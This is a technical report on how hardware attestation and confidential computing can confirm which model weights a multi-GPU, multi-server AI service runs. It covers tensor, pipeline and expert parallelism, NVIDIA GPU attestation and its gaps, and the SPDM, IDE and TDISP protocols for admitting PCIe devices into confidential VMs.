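# Attesting Multi-GPU and Multi-Server Clusters That Serve Large AI Models

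## How large models are spread over many GPUs, and what attestation adds

Hardware attestation lets someone remotely check what a computer is running. A chip inside the computer signs a statement about its identity and about the firmware and software on the machine. That person, or a service acting for them, checks the signature and compares the statement with what they expected. Chip makers built the technique for single processors and single virtual machines. The largest AI models run on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once, often in several servers, and pieces of every calculation travel over the links between them.

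Suppose an auditor has examined a model, and a user later sends a prompt to a service that claims to run it. Both want to know that the answer came from that model, but the company that runs the servers controls their host software and could load a different model. Whether attestation can confirm which model answered depends on how much of the system it covers, and that depends on how a large model is spread over its hardware.

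### Why one GPU is not enough

A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A trillion parameters take up 1 TB at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 2 TB at 16 bits. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. An eight-GPU server therefore has about 1.46 TB. The 8-bit model needs at least six GPUs. The 16-bit model needs at least eleven, so it requires a second server.

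These are lower bounds, because the GPUs also need room for the KV cache, the intermediate results they keep for every conversation in progress. NVIDIA's page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists one server as enough for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits but several as needed at 16, although the 1.35 TB of 16-bit weights would just fit in eight B200s.

Developers can shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and its quantised version runs on four B200s, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Four B200s hold 732 GB, so that version must use fewer than six bits per parameter on average. Some models still need more than one server. The Chinese developer Kimi says its open K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters.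 According to the columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the weights take up about 1.4 TB, or four bits per parameter, and the official advice is to use at least 64 accelerators.

### Four ways to divide the work

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, a vector of numbers called activations passes through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies it by large matrices of weights. A toy layer is enough to show the options. Let the activations be x = (1, 2) and let the weight matrix A have the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). Then

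xA = (1×3 + 2×5, 1×4 + 2×6) = (13, 16).

**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrix itself across GPUs. One GPU holds the first row of A and the first activation, and computes 1 × (3, 4) = (3, 4). Another holds the second row and the second activation, and computes 2 × (5, 6) = (10, 12). Both GPUs need the sum of these results, (13, 16), before they can continue, so they add them and share the total in an operation called an all-reduce. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, count two all-reduces per layer for every token the model generates, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block.

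**Pipeline parallelism** keeps each matrix whole and assigns different layers to different GPUs. The GPU with the early layers computes (13, 16) by itself and sends it to the GPU with the next layers. Data passes only between neighbouring stages, once per boundary for each token.

Tensor parallelism moves much more data between GPUs than pipeline parallelism. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for this traffic and checks them by profiling Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. For a model with L layers, activation vectors of h numbers, and b bytes per number, the all-reduces among t GPUs move (2L + 1) × h × b × 2(t − 1)/t bytes per token. The extra 1 is for the step that turns tokens into vectors. A pipeline of p stages moves (p − 1) × 2 × h × b bytes per token. Llama-3.1-8B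 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. On four GPUs at 16 bits per number, tensor parallelism therefore moves about 800 KB per token in 65 separate all-reduces, while a pipeline moves about 49 KB. With tensor parallelism, a reply of 128 tokens takes more than 8,000 all-reduces.

**Expert parallelism** suits mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large set of alternative matrices, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but as 快刀青衣 points out, all 896 have to be held in memory. The operator spreads them over the GPUs. In the toy example, the vector (1, 2) is sent to the GPU that holds the chosen matrix, and that GPU sends back (13, 16). *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes the two transfers as all-to-all exchanges, since any GPU may have tokens for any other, and they recur at every expert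 layer.

**Data parallelism** copies the weights. One group of GPUs multiplies one user's vector by A while another group, with its own copy of A, serves someone else. The groups exchange nothing during the calculation, but the copies take more memory, as *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) notes. An auditor who checks one copy learns nothing about the others, any of which may have answered a given user.

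Large services combine four kinds of parallelism. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of Alibaba's serving engine, describes tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism for models too big for one server, data parallelism across the cluster, and expert parallelism for mixture-of-experts models.

In all these schemes, the GPUs send activations over the links, while the weights stay in place after loading. Activations carry information about the user's prompt and determine the output. If someone on the link between the two GPUs changes the 12 in (10, 12) to a 20, the receiving GPU computes (13, 24) and continues from there, with nothing in the arithmetic to reveal the change. An attacker can therefore alter the answer even when every GPU holds the genuine weights.

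### The path of a request

A prompt reaches a server through its network card and goes into CPU memory, where the serving software turns the text into tokens. The tokens then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, to a GPU. The model weights took the same route when the service started.

From there most of the traffic runs between GPUs. NVIDIA's servers have a separate link for this, NVLink, and switch chips called NVSwitches that connect every GPU to every other. NVIDIA gives the speed of the Blackwell version as 1.8 TB per second per GPU, 36 times that of 400-gigabit Ethernet. Because of this gap, operators prefer to keep tensor parallelism on NVLink and use a pipeline between servers. Xu and colleagues describe this as the common arrangement.

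If the next layers are in a second server, the activations travel from the first server's network card through cables and switches to the second server's card. They may pass through the memory of both CPUs, or go directly from one GPU's memory to the other's using GPUDirect RDMA, which bypasses the CPUs. When the last layer has finished, the new token goes back over PCIe to the CPU and out to the user, and the process repeats for the next token.

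NVLink can now connect GPUs across servers as well as within one. Before NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, at most eight GPUs could share an NVLink network. The NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single rack, so a model whose GPUs communicate only over NVLink can still depend on many CPUs.

### The operator as adversary

Whoever runs these machines, whether a cloud company, a hosting firm or the model's developer, controls the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines. On an ordinary server, that control is enough to read or change anything in memory. Asad and Grunseid say that prompts, outputs and weights need protection from the hypervisor, the host operating system, other tenants and people with physical access.

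Even an operator with no interest in spying has a commercial motive to serve a lower-precision model than the one it sells, because that version needs fewer GPUs. The weights of a trillion-parameter model need at least eleven B200s at 16-bit precision but fit on three at 4-bit. Users see only the output text, and a slightly worse model is hard to recognise from that.

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates, so the operator's hypervisor can start and stop it but cannot read or alter its contents. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A confidential VM is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can prove to outsiders what the machine loaded into it. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a mode that extends the protected area from the CPU to the GPU.

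*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's own design goals for this mode. The host should not be able to read or change code and data, and a probe on the PCIe or memory bus should reveal nothing. The goals exclude protection against sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, so an operator can still cut the power. Asad and Grunseid ran real models on eight protected B200s, but they measured speed and assumed the security worked.

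### A challenge and its answer

Isolation is of little use to users who cannot tell whether it is switched on, and attestation lets them check. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the usual names for the parties and messages in attestation.

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a model in a rented confidential VM.

1. The hospital's *verifier*, a program or service that does the checking, sends the VM a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
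2. The VM returns *evidence*: a set of *measurements*, together with the nonce, under a signature that the hardware produces. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software, configuration or data, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes.
3. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the known-good hashes that a vendor or auditor has published.
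4. The verifier passes its result to the *relying party*, here the hospital, which decides whether to send the notes.

The nonce prevents the operator from answering with evidence saved earlier, when the machine was in good order. But it only shows that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in the evidence may be much older than the signature, for instance if the machine recorded them when it booted.

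The user has to run this check or choose who does. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an operator who attests the hardware before handing over a VM. This is good practice and may well catch a device that someone tampered with in shipping, but it doesn't protect the user from the operator. They advise the user to attest the VM separately.

Each GPU produces its own evidence, so a cluster produces many reports. The claim that an answer came from the audited weights depends on every part in the table below.

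| Part | What it handles | What a dishonest operator could try |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The weight files | Substitute other weights before loading |
| CPU and confidential VM | Prompts, outputs, serving software | Run altered software, or no confidential VM at all |
| PCIe links | Weights during loading, tokens afterwards | Read or change data on the way to a GPU |
| Each GPU | Its share of the weights, activations, KV cache | Use old firmware or leave protection off |
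| NVLink and NVSwitches | Partial sums, expert traffic | Read activations or alter results |
| Network cards, cables and switches | Activations between servers | Do the same, or redirect traffic to an unchecked machine |
| Every further server | Other layers, experts or whole copies | Attest one server and answer from another |

### Secrecy is not proof of identity

People use confidential computing for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is secrecy, so that the operator cannot read the user's data or the developer's weights. The second is model identity, so that an outsider can establish which weights produced an output.

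A system can keep prompts secret and still serve the wrong model. Suppose an operator runs a confidential VM with genuine GPUs and encrypts every link, but loads the cheaper 4-bit model instead of the one the user expects. No prompt leaks, and the attestation may still be accurate. As Asad and Grunseid describe it, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Weights usually load later from a disk, and they appear in the evidence only if a measured program hashes them and adds the hash.

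The oldest use of attestation for AI models has the same gap. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep a model secret from its own customers, so it releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. Because the manufacturer knows what it encrypted, it has good reason to believe that the right weights are on a trustworthy device. But this process doesn't show the device's user which weights those are.

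Customers may also reasonably want proof of which model they are getting, even when its weights are public. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, for example, but a host could still serve a cut-down copy instead.

Keeping data secret and keeping the answer correct require different protections on a link. An eavesdropper who reads the partial result (10, 12) without changing it breaches secrecy but does not affect the answer. To corrupt the answer, an attacker has to alter the traffic, and encryption alone does not prevent that. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that changes to encrypted data can introduce errors that nobody notices. NVIDIA therefore uses AES-GCM, a cipher that attaches an authentication tag to each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match.

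## How a single GPU proves its identity and firmware

Attesting a cluster starts with attesting each GPU. Before software in a confidential VM sends weights or prompts to a GPU, it should confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device running known firmware. The attestation procedure is the same for a single Hopper or Blackwell GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

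NVIDIA publishes only an outline of what happens inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed more of it on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed-source software and comparing the results with the company's patents.

### The fused key and secure boot

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique private key burned into fuses on the chip. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key, so the GPU can prove its identity with signatures that no other device can produce.

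The fused key identifies the chip but not the firmware running on it. When the GPU starts, it therefore goes through secure boot, in which each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Gu and colleagues take the order from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The chain begins with a separate security chip, if the board has one, and continues through three small processors inside the GPU:

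- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and exchanges commands with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and checks incoming data, and wipes memory after use. It probably also produces the attestation report.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so on its way to the GPU it passes through memory that the host can alter. The driver sends the FSP the firmware's address and signature. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware and then checks the signature, so changing the original afterwards doesn't affect the copy. That first part then copies and checks the rest. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

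Secure boot checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. It doesn't show a remote user which version is running, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature.

### Agreeing on keys

The driver in the confidential VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and exchanging keys with them. They agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the host can't learn it by reading their messages.

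A toy version uses the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks its own secret number, 15, and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The driver computes 19⁶, the GPU computes 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. The host sees only 8 and 19 exchanged, and with numbers of realistic size it could not feasibly work out the shared result from them.

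Diffie-Hellman protects against eavesdroppers but does not by itself identify the other party. A dishonest host could try to pose as the GPU, so the VM also needs the GPU's certificate and signature.

The driver and the GPU use the shared secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them for an H100. If the driver shuts down, the keys are lost. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the GPU will not start another session until a reset has wiped it.

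### Checking the evidence

Gu and colleagues describe the check as a verifier inside the confidential VM carries it out:

1. The verifier collects five certificates, which link the key that signs the GPU's report to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
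3. It requests a report, supplying a nonce. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, along with data identifying its driver and firmware versions, and signs the whole report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. It downloads two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics board. NVIDIA calls these files reference integrity manifests (RIMs). The verifier checks their signatures and compares their values with the GPU's measurements.

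The GPU signs the report with an attestation key rather than with the fused key itself. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, and certifies it with the fused key. Changing that firmware changes the attestation key, so the signature is tied to both the firmware and the chip.

Old firmware can pass verification because the verifier selects the RIMs by the versions named in the report, so it compares an old release with that release's own RIM. A user who wants recent firmware also has to check the version numbers, unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificates for the old RIMs.

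The verifier can also run outside the VM. For example, a VM can send its GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA runs. An outside verifier matters when the operator built the VM, because the operator then also chose any verifier inside it.

The user has to trust NVIDIA a great deal, because the company designs the chip, signs the firmware, certifies the keys and publishes the reference values. A local verifier avoids NRAS but still depends on NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services. No independent party in this procedure establishes that the approved firmware is free of flaws.

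### What the result covers

The verifier produces its result as a signed bundle in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. NVIDIA puts an overall result in one token and the details for each device in another. The individual statements in a token are called claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists all of them, and the main ones answer these questions:

| Question | Claims in the current version |
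|---|---|
| Is the GPU genuine? | Status, expiry and revocation of its certificates; validity of the report's signature |
| Is the report fresh? | Whether the nonce matches |
| What is it running? | Driver and VBIOS versions |
| Is that the approved code? | Whether the measurements match the RIMs |
| Is it in a safe state? | Whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is on |
| Which GPU is it? | Hardware model and a unique identifier |

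The list has no claim for model weights, the serving software or any other program that runs on the GPU, so a GPU that serves a cheaper 4-bit copy of the model would still pass.

GPU attestation only partly covers the driver. The token includes the driver's version, but the driver runs on the CPU, inside the confidential VM. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration, so a user needs the VM's evidence to know whether someone has modified the driver's code, the serving software, or any program that hashes the weights as they load. Intel, whose attestation service can combine CPU and GPU results in one token, warns that GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing.

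There is also no separate claim showing whether the GPU is in confidential mode. The measurements may reflect the mode, since they cover configuration as well as firmware. But NVIDIA's attestation toolkit also works on GPUs outside confidential VMs, so a relying party should not treat a successful result as proof that the mode is on. Software inside the VM can query the driver for the mode, but the reading is only as trustworthy as that software.

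### Who decides that the GPU is ready

In confidential mode, a GPU does not run programs until someone marks it as ready. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* describes this ready state as a setting that controls whether the GPU accepts client requests. The clients are programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, such as the software that serves a language model.

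NVIDIA's white paper implies that the ready state is a consequence of attestation. In Nertney and Mandakolathur's sequence, the key exchange is step 5, attestation is step 6, and CUDA programs can run in step 7 only if attestation succeeded.

Asad and Grunseid's August 2026 benchmark paper describes a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation evidence has passed validation. If this is correct, a GPU that failed the check could not exchange encrypted data with the VM, whatever the VM's software did.

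The white paper contradicts this: in its sequence, the driver and GPU exchange encrypted messages from step 5, before attestation. Gu and colleagues also place the key exchange in the GPU's startup. Asad and Grunseid did not test attestation, so the white paper's order is more credible. A narrower version of their statement may still hold, because CUDA programs get their keys from the driver when they start, and they cannot start before the GPU is ready. But in that case the driver, which is software inside the VM, withholds the keys.

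The documentation for NVIDIA's attestation toolkit confirms that nothing happens automatically. After a successful check, the user or a management program has to mark the GPU as ready with this command:

`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

Anyone with root (administrator) access inside the VM can run the command, and it contains no token or signature to show that attestation took place. For instance, Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* tells customers to run it after every reboot. The instructions place it after a check that confidential mode is on, with no attestation in between.

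According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the driver uses the ready state to track whether the system has passed attestation. If someone later sets it back to 0, the driver will not load until the VM restarts. The guide does not specify whether the GPU's firmware would refuse work from a modified driver that ignored the setting.

The ready state is useful to people who control their own VM because it stops their programs from using a GPU before their startup script has checked it. It protects remote users of someone else's service much less. An operator could delete the attestation step from the startup script, keep the command that marks the GPU as ready, and serve prompts on a GPU with outdated firmware, while the service looked normal to users.

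The remedy is to measure the software that sets the ready state. If the CPU's measurement of the VM at launch includes the startup script, deleting the script's attestation step changes that measurement. Users can then reject the VM if they check its evidence and know that the expected script attests the GPU before setting the ready state.

NVIDIA's designs for confidential containers, packaged applications that each run in a small confidential VM, handle this more carefully. In NVIDIA's *Early Access* release for Hopper GPUs, an attestation agent inside the VM moves the GPU into the ready state as part of remote attestation. NVIDIA's reference architecture adds a service called Trustee, which releases secrets, such as the key to encrypted weights, only after it has verified the hardware and software. An operator who tampers with the VM might still be able to mark the GPU as ready but would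 not get the key. Public weights need no key, so users of those models still have to check the evidence themselves.

Attestation at startup also becomes stale. A reply in *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, recommends periodically re-attesting the GPU from inside the VM while the workload runs.

### How data reaches the GPU

The CPU prevents devices from reading a confidential VM's private memory, and a GPU in confidential mode prevents the host from reading most of its own. To get data from one to the other, NVIDIA uses a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both can reach and that the operator can read. Model weights cross it as follows:

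1. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts a block of weights with AES-GCM and puts the result in the bounce buffer, along with an authentication tag.
2. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the block over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the GPU's protected memory.

Results return the same way in reverse. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU, they counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer.

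The tag exposes any change to a message, but an attacker could also record a valid message and send it again later. NVIDIA prevents this with a counter. AES-GCM needs a different 96-bit number, called an initialisation vector, for every message, and NVIDIA increases it by one each time. The sender and receiver each keep their own count. If the host replays message 7 when the receiver expects message 8, the receiver computes the tag using 8, finds that it does not match and rejects the message. Swapping two messages or leaving one out fails for the same reason. The numbers must never repeat under the same key, so NVIDIA's software replaces the key periodically.

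Inside the GPU, the weights are stored in the compute protected region, which takes up most of the memory. Gu and colleagues point out that the GPU needs plaintext to compute with, although Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted. Access control protects the weights there. A firewall blocks the host from reading the region over PCIe, and a processing unit that has accessed the region can no longer access memory outside it. Only engines that encrypt their output may copy data out. An attacker who could open the chip package and probe the memory connections might still read the data.

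A PCIe protocol called TDISP is meant to replace bounce buffers by giving an approved device direct access to the VM's memory, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not yet support the CPU features this requires.

### What outside researchers could and could not confirm

Gu and colleagues tested how much of the GPU a hostile host can still see in confidential mode. A host normally controls a GPU through a 16 MB window of registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones are harmless,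 and they ask the company to explain them.

They also examined six routes by which data travels between the confidential VM and the GPU.

| Route | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Message headers and queue positions, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timing, which hints at the size of a transfer |
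| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs; low risk |
| Automatic movement of memory pages between CPU and GPU | Some queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | The wipe commands, which it can read but not alter, and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

An attacker can find the exposed command headers because the driver keeps a table of their addresses in unprotected memory, and the table's first entry is the table's own address. The attacker can scan memory page by page for a location that contains its own address, then follow the table to every message.

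Gu and colleagues reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA but did not demonstrate an attack that reads a prompt or changes a model's answer. The commands are encrypted or signed, so if a host redirects the GPU to forged commands, they should fail the signature check. Their work covers only one H100 at a time, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, while Asad and Grunseid's B200s ran driver 595.

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about which processor handles attestation and sets up confidential mode. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to the company's patents. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. They are more concerned that SEC2 cannot encrypt, which leaves its completion signals exposed. They found no explanation for this limitation.

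The CUDA route matters most for a served model because it carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the right kinds of keys and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's description of the bounce buffer. But they could not follow the data through the closed software, and they call their account of this route speculation. The attestation report cannot confirm that account, because a matching measurement shows only that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released.

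## Bringing PCIe devices into a confidential VM: SPDM, IDE and TDISP

NVIDIA's bounce buffer works around a restriction on every PCIe device: the CPU keeps devices out of a confidential VM's private memory. Chip makers have agreed on a standard way to lift this restriction for devices that pass a check. It combines three protocols:

- SPDM, which NVIDIA's driver already uses with GPUs, authenticates the device and sets up an encrypted session with it.
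- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link and detects changes to it.
- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) locks the device's settings while software in the VM inspects them, then admits the device to the VM's private memory.

### Why devices start on the outside

A PCIe device can read and write a computer's memory without going through the CPU's cores. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and GPUs normally use it to fetch data. In a confidential VM, DMA would be a security hole because the operator chooses, installs and configures the devices. For example, a network card with altered firmware could copy out every prompt.

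Intel and AMD both close this security hole by dividing the VM's memory into a private part and a part shared with the host. Intel's CPUs treat all PCIe devices as untrusted by default and let them access only the shared part (Intel, 2025, *TDX Connect Architecture Specification*). AMD's CPUs treat a request from any device as if it came from the host's software (AMD, 2023, *AMD SEV-TIO* white paper).

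All data then has to cross shared memory, which significantly slows fast devices, according to another Intel white paper. AMD notes that this is easier for some devices than others. A disk can store data that the VM has already encrypted without ever needing the key, but a GPU has to compute on the plaintext, so it needs keys and a protocol for using them. NVIDIA designed its own protocol, whereas any manufacturer can build a device that supports TDISP.

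Direct access to private memory removes the extra copying but gives a dishonest operator more to attack.

| What the operator could try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Install a fake device, or a real one with old firmware | SPDM certificates and measurements |
| Read or alter packets on the link, or pose as the device | IDE encryption and authentication |
| Change the device's settings after the VM has checked them | The TDISP lock |
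| Connect the VM to the registers of a different device | The TDISP interface report |

### A security manager at each end

The hypervisor normally sets up devices, but a confidential VM cannot rely on it, so TDISP assigns the sensitive work to two other components. The TEE security manager (TSM) runs on the host's CPU or in a coprocessor, isolated from the hypervisor. The device security manager (DSM) is part of the device. The TSM sends requests, and the DSM carries them out and tracks the device's state.

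The two managers exchange messages through a mailbox in the device's configuration registers. The host controls these registers, so the hypervisor copies each message across. Once the SPDM session exists, AES-256-GCM encryption protects the messages, so the hypervisor cannot forge them. It can still drop or delay them, which may stop a device from being admitted.

Linux on the host could in principle set up link encryption without a TSM. According to Torvalds's merge message in *Pull PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication from Dan Williams*, the only reason to involve the TSM is so that a confidential VM can later ask it, "can you certify this device?" The VM could not trust an answer from host Linux, because the operator controls the host.

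TDISP admits *interfaces* into a confidential VM. An interface can be an entire device, which is the simplest case for a GPU that serves a large model. Many devices can also appear as several smaller ones, each a separate interface, so that different VMs can share the hardware. Each interface has its own TDISP state, but all the interfaces of a device share one SPDM session and, by default, one encrypted link.

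### One assignment, step by step

Suppose the hospital's confidential VM is to receive a GPU that supports TDISP. On an Intel server, the process would go like this:

1. The hypervisor discovers that the GPU supports TDISP and asks the TSM to connect to it. The TSM and the GPU agree on protocol versions and algorithms, the GPU sends its certificates, and the two exchange keys.
2. The GPU sends signed measurements of its firmware and configuration. The TSM gives the certificates and measurements to the hypervisor, which stores them, and keeps a SHA-384 hash of the whole bundle.
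3. The TSM sets the link keys. It sends them to the GPU through the SPDM session and installs the same keys in the root port, the CPU's end of the PCIe connection.
4. The hypervisor gives the VM the GPU as an ordinary, untrusted device, because it may not know whether the VM supports TDISP. Software in the VM notices that the GPU does, and asks for it to be bound to the VM.
5. The TSM tells the GPU to lock its configuration. The hypervisor prepares the memory mappings between the VM and the GPU, but they stay inactive.
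6. The TSM fetches the interface report, which describes the locked configuration, and hashes it. The hypervisor hands the report to the VM with the stored certificates and measurements.
7. Software in the VM checks all three documents, or sends them to an outside verifier. It also hashes them and gives the hashes to the TSM, which compares them with its own. If the hypervisor has changed or swapped a document, the hashes differ.
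8. The VM accepts the memory mappings and tells the TSM that it is ready. It then asks the hypervisor to have the GPU started. The TSM writes the start message, the hypervisor delivers it, and the GPU begins work.

The interface report in step 6 shows where the device's registers appear in the VM's memory. A program controls a GPU by writing to those addresses, so whoever maps them could misdirect the program's commands. AMD says the report can reveal when the hypervisor has mapped registers in the wrong order, with gaps, or to a different device.

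The measurements from step 2 may be old by the time the VM sees them, because the hypervisor can store them and give the same copy to one VM after another. Intel also lets a VM request new measurements with its own nonce, which the GPU signs together with the measurements. This helps a verifier check whether the operator has installed a recent firmware fix.

The GPU signs the measurements even though the SPDM session already protects them in transit. The signature can be checked by a verifier outside the server. It also helps if the GPU firmware that handles the session is compromised, because that firmware could invent measurements but could not sign them without a key held deeper in the chip.

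### The four states

The DSM keeps every interface in one of four states.

| State | What is possible | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change any setting. The device cannot reach private memory and should hold no confidential data. | A lock request leads to CONFIG_LOCKED |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The VM can inspect the settings. The device cannot use DMA. | A start request leads to RUN |
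| RUN | The device and the VM can reach each other's private memory. The settings stay locked. | Unbinding leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED |
| ERROR | The device must not expose the VM's data and rejects the VM's memory requests. | Unbinding leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED |

An interface enters the error state from CONFIG_LOCKED or RUN if someone changes a locked setting or the device detects another threat to the VM's data. AMD's example is a change to the base address registers, which determine where the device's registers appear in memory. If an operator could change them while a model was running, the VM might send its next commands to another device. According to the Linux documentation, the two switches that let a device start transfers and respond to memory requests must also stay unchanged. Manufacturers can add their own conditions.

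A device that holds a VM's data must erase it before returning to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, so that the next customer cannot read it. The hypervisor can force the device back to this state at any time, so TDISP protects the data but does not guarantee that the VM keeps its GPU.

Intel warns that if a VM requests a device's removal and the hypervisor falsely reports that it has removed the device, the VM might reuse memory that the device can still read. The VM should query the TSM for the interface's state instead of relying on the hypervisor's report.

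### How the CPU recognises trusted traffic

Once a GPU is running, the CPU has to distinguish its requests from those of devices that no VM has accepted. Each IDE packet has a T bit for this purpose, and an interface in the RUN state sets it to 1 on its memory requests.

The root port decrypts and authenticates the packet, then passes it to the IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use and checks what they may access. Intel's IOMMU has two sets of translation tables. The hypervisor manages one set, for ordinary requests, and the TSM manages the other, for requests with a T bit of 1. Only the TSM's tables map addresses to private memory.

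Suppose the hospital's GPU and an unapproved network card both try to read the same private page. The GPU's request arrives with T = 1, so the IOMMU uses the TSM's tables and finds the page. The IOMMU looks up the network card's request in the hypervisor's tables, which cannot grant access to private memory. If the card sets the T bit, the root port rejects the packet because the card has no IDE key to authenticate it.

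IDE can encrypt traffic separately on each hop or end to end between the root port and the device. The first method would require the VM to trust any PCIe switch on the route, since the switch would decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. Intel and AMD both use the end-to-end method, *selective IDE*, in which a switch forwards packets without having the keys. This helps in servers with many GPUs, which often have switches between the CPUs and GPUs.

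### Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel implements TDISP in TDX Connect, and AMD implements it in SEV-TIO. The same GPU could therefore in principle work with either, but the two divide the work on the CPU side differently.

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| TSM | The TDX module, software in a protected CPU mode | Firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, a coprocessor |
| Delivery of device evidence to the VM | The hypervisor passes it on and the TSM confirms the hashes | The secure processor provides it through a protected channel |
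| Control of DMA | Separate translation tables for trusted requests | A table that links each interface to a VM, plus a check on who owns the page |
| Acceptance by the VM | The VM activates mappings that the hypervisor prepared | The VM asks the secure processor to grant access |

AMD checks page ownership using SEV-SNP's existing reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory. When a GPU requests a page, the IOMMU looks up which VM has accepted that GPU, then checks whether the page belongs to the same VM. The hypervisor cannot write to the table that links GPUs to VMs.

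The reverse map table also protects the VM's access to the GPU's registers. Each page's entry has a bit that only the VM, or the secure processor acting for it, can set. If the hypervisor changes the entry, the hardware clears the bit, and the VM's next access to the page causes an exception instead of reaching the wrong device.

Like Intel's design, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) implements the TSM as software in a protected CPU mode. In April 2026, developers posted *coco/TSM*, a set of draft Linux patches for Arm VMs. Software in the VM checks hashes of the device's certificates, measurements and interface report, and enables DMA only after attestation succeeds.

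### Who should start the device

Linux developers have had to decide whether the host (the operator's side) or the guest (the VM) should move a device from locked to running. Wang, an NVIDIA engineer, raised the issue in February 2024, when Dan Williams of Intel proposed a Linux service through which host software could control the TSM. Wang asked how this would fit a guest-driven model, and whether the host's VM software would start the process when the guest requested it.

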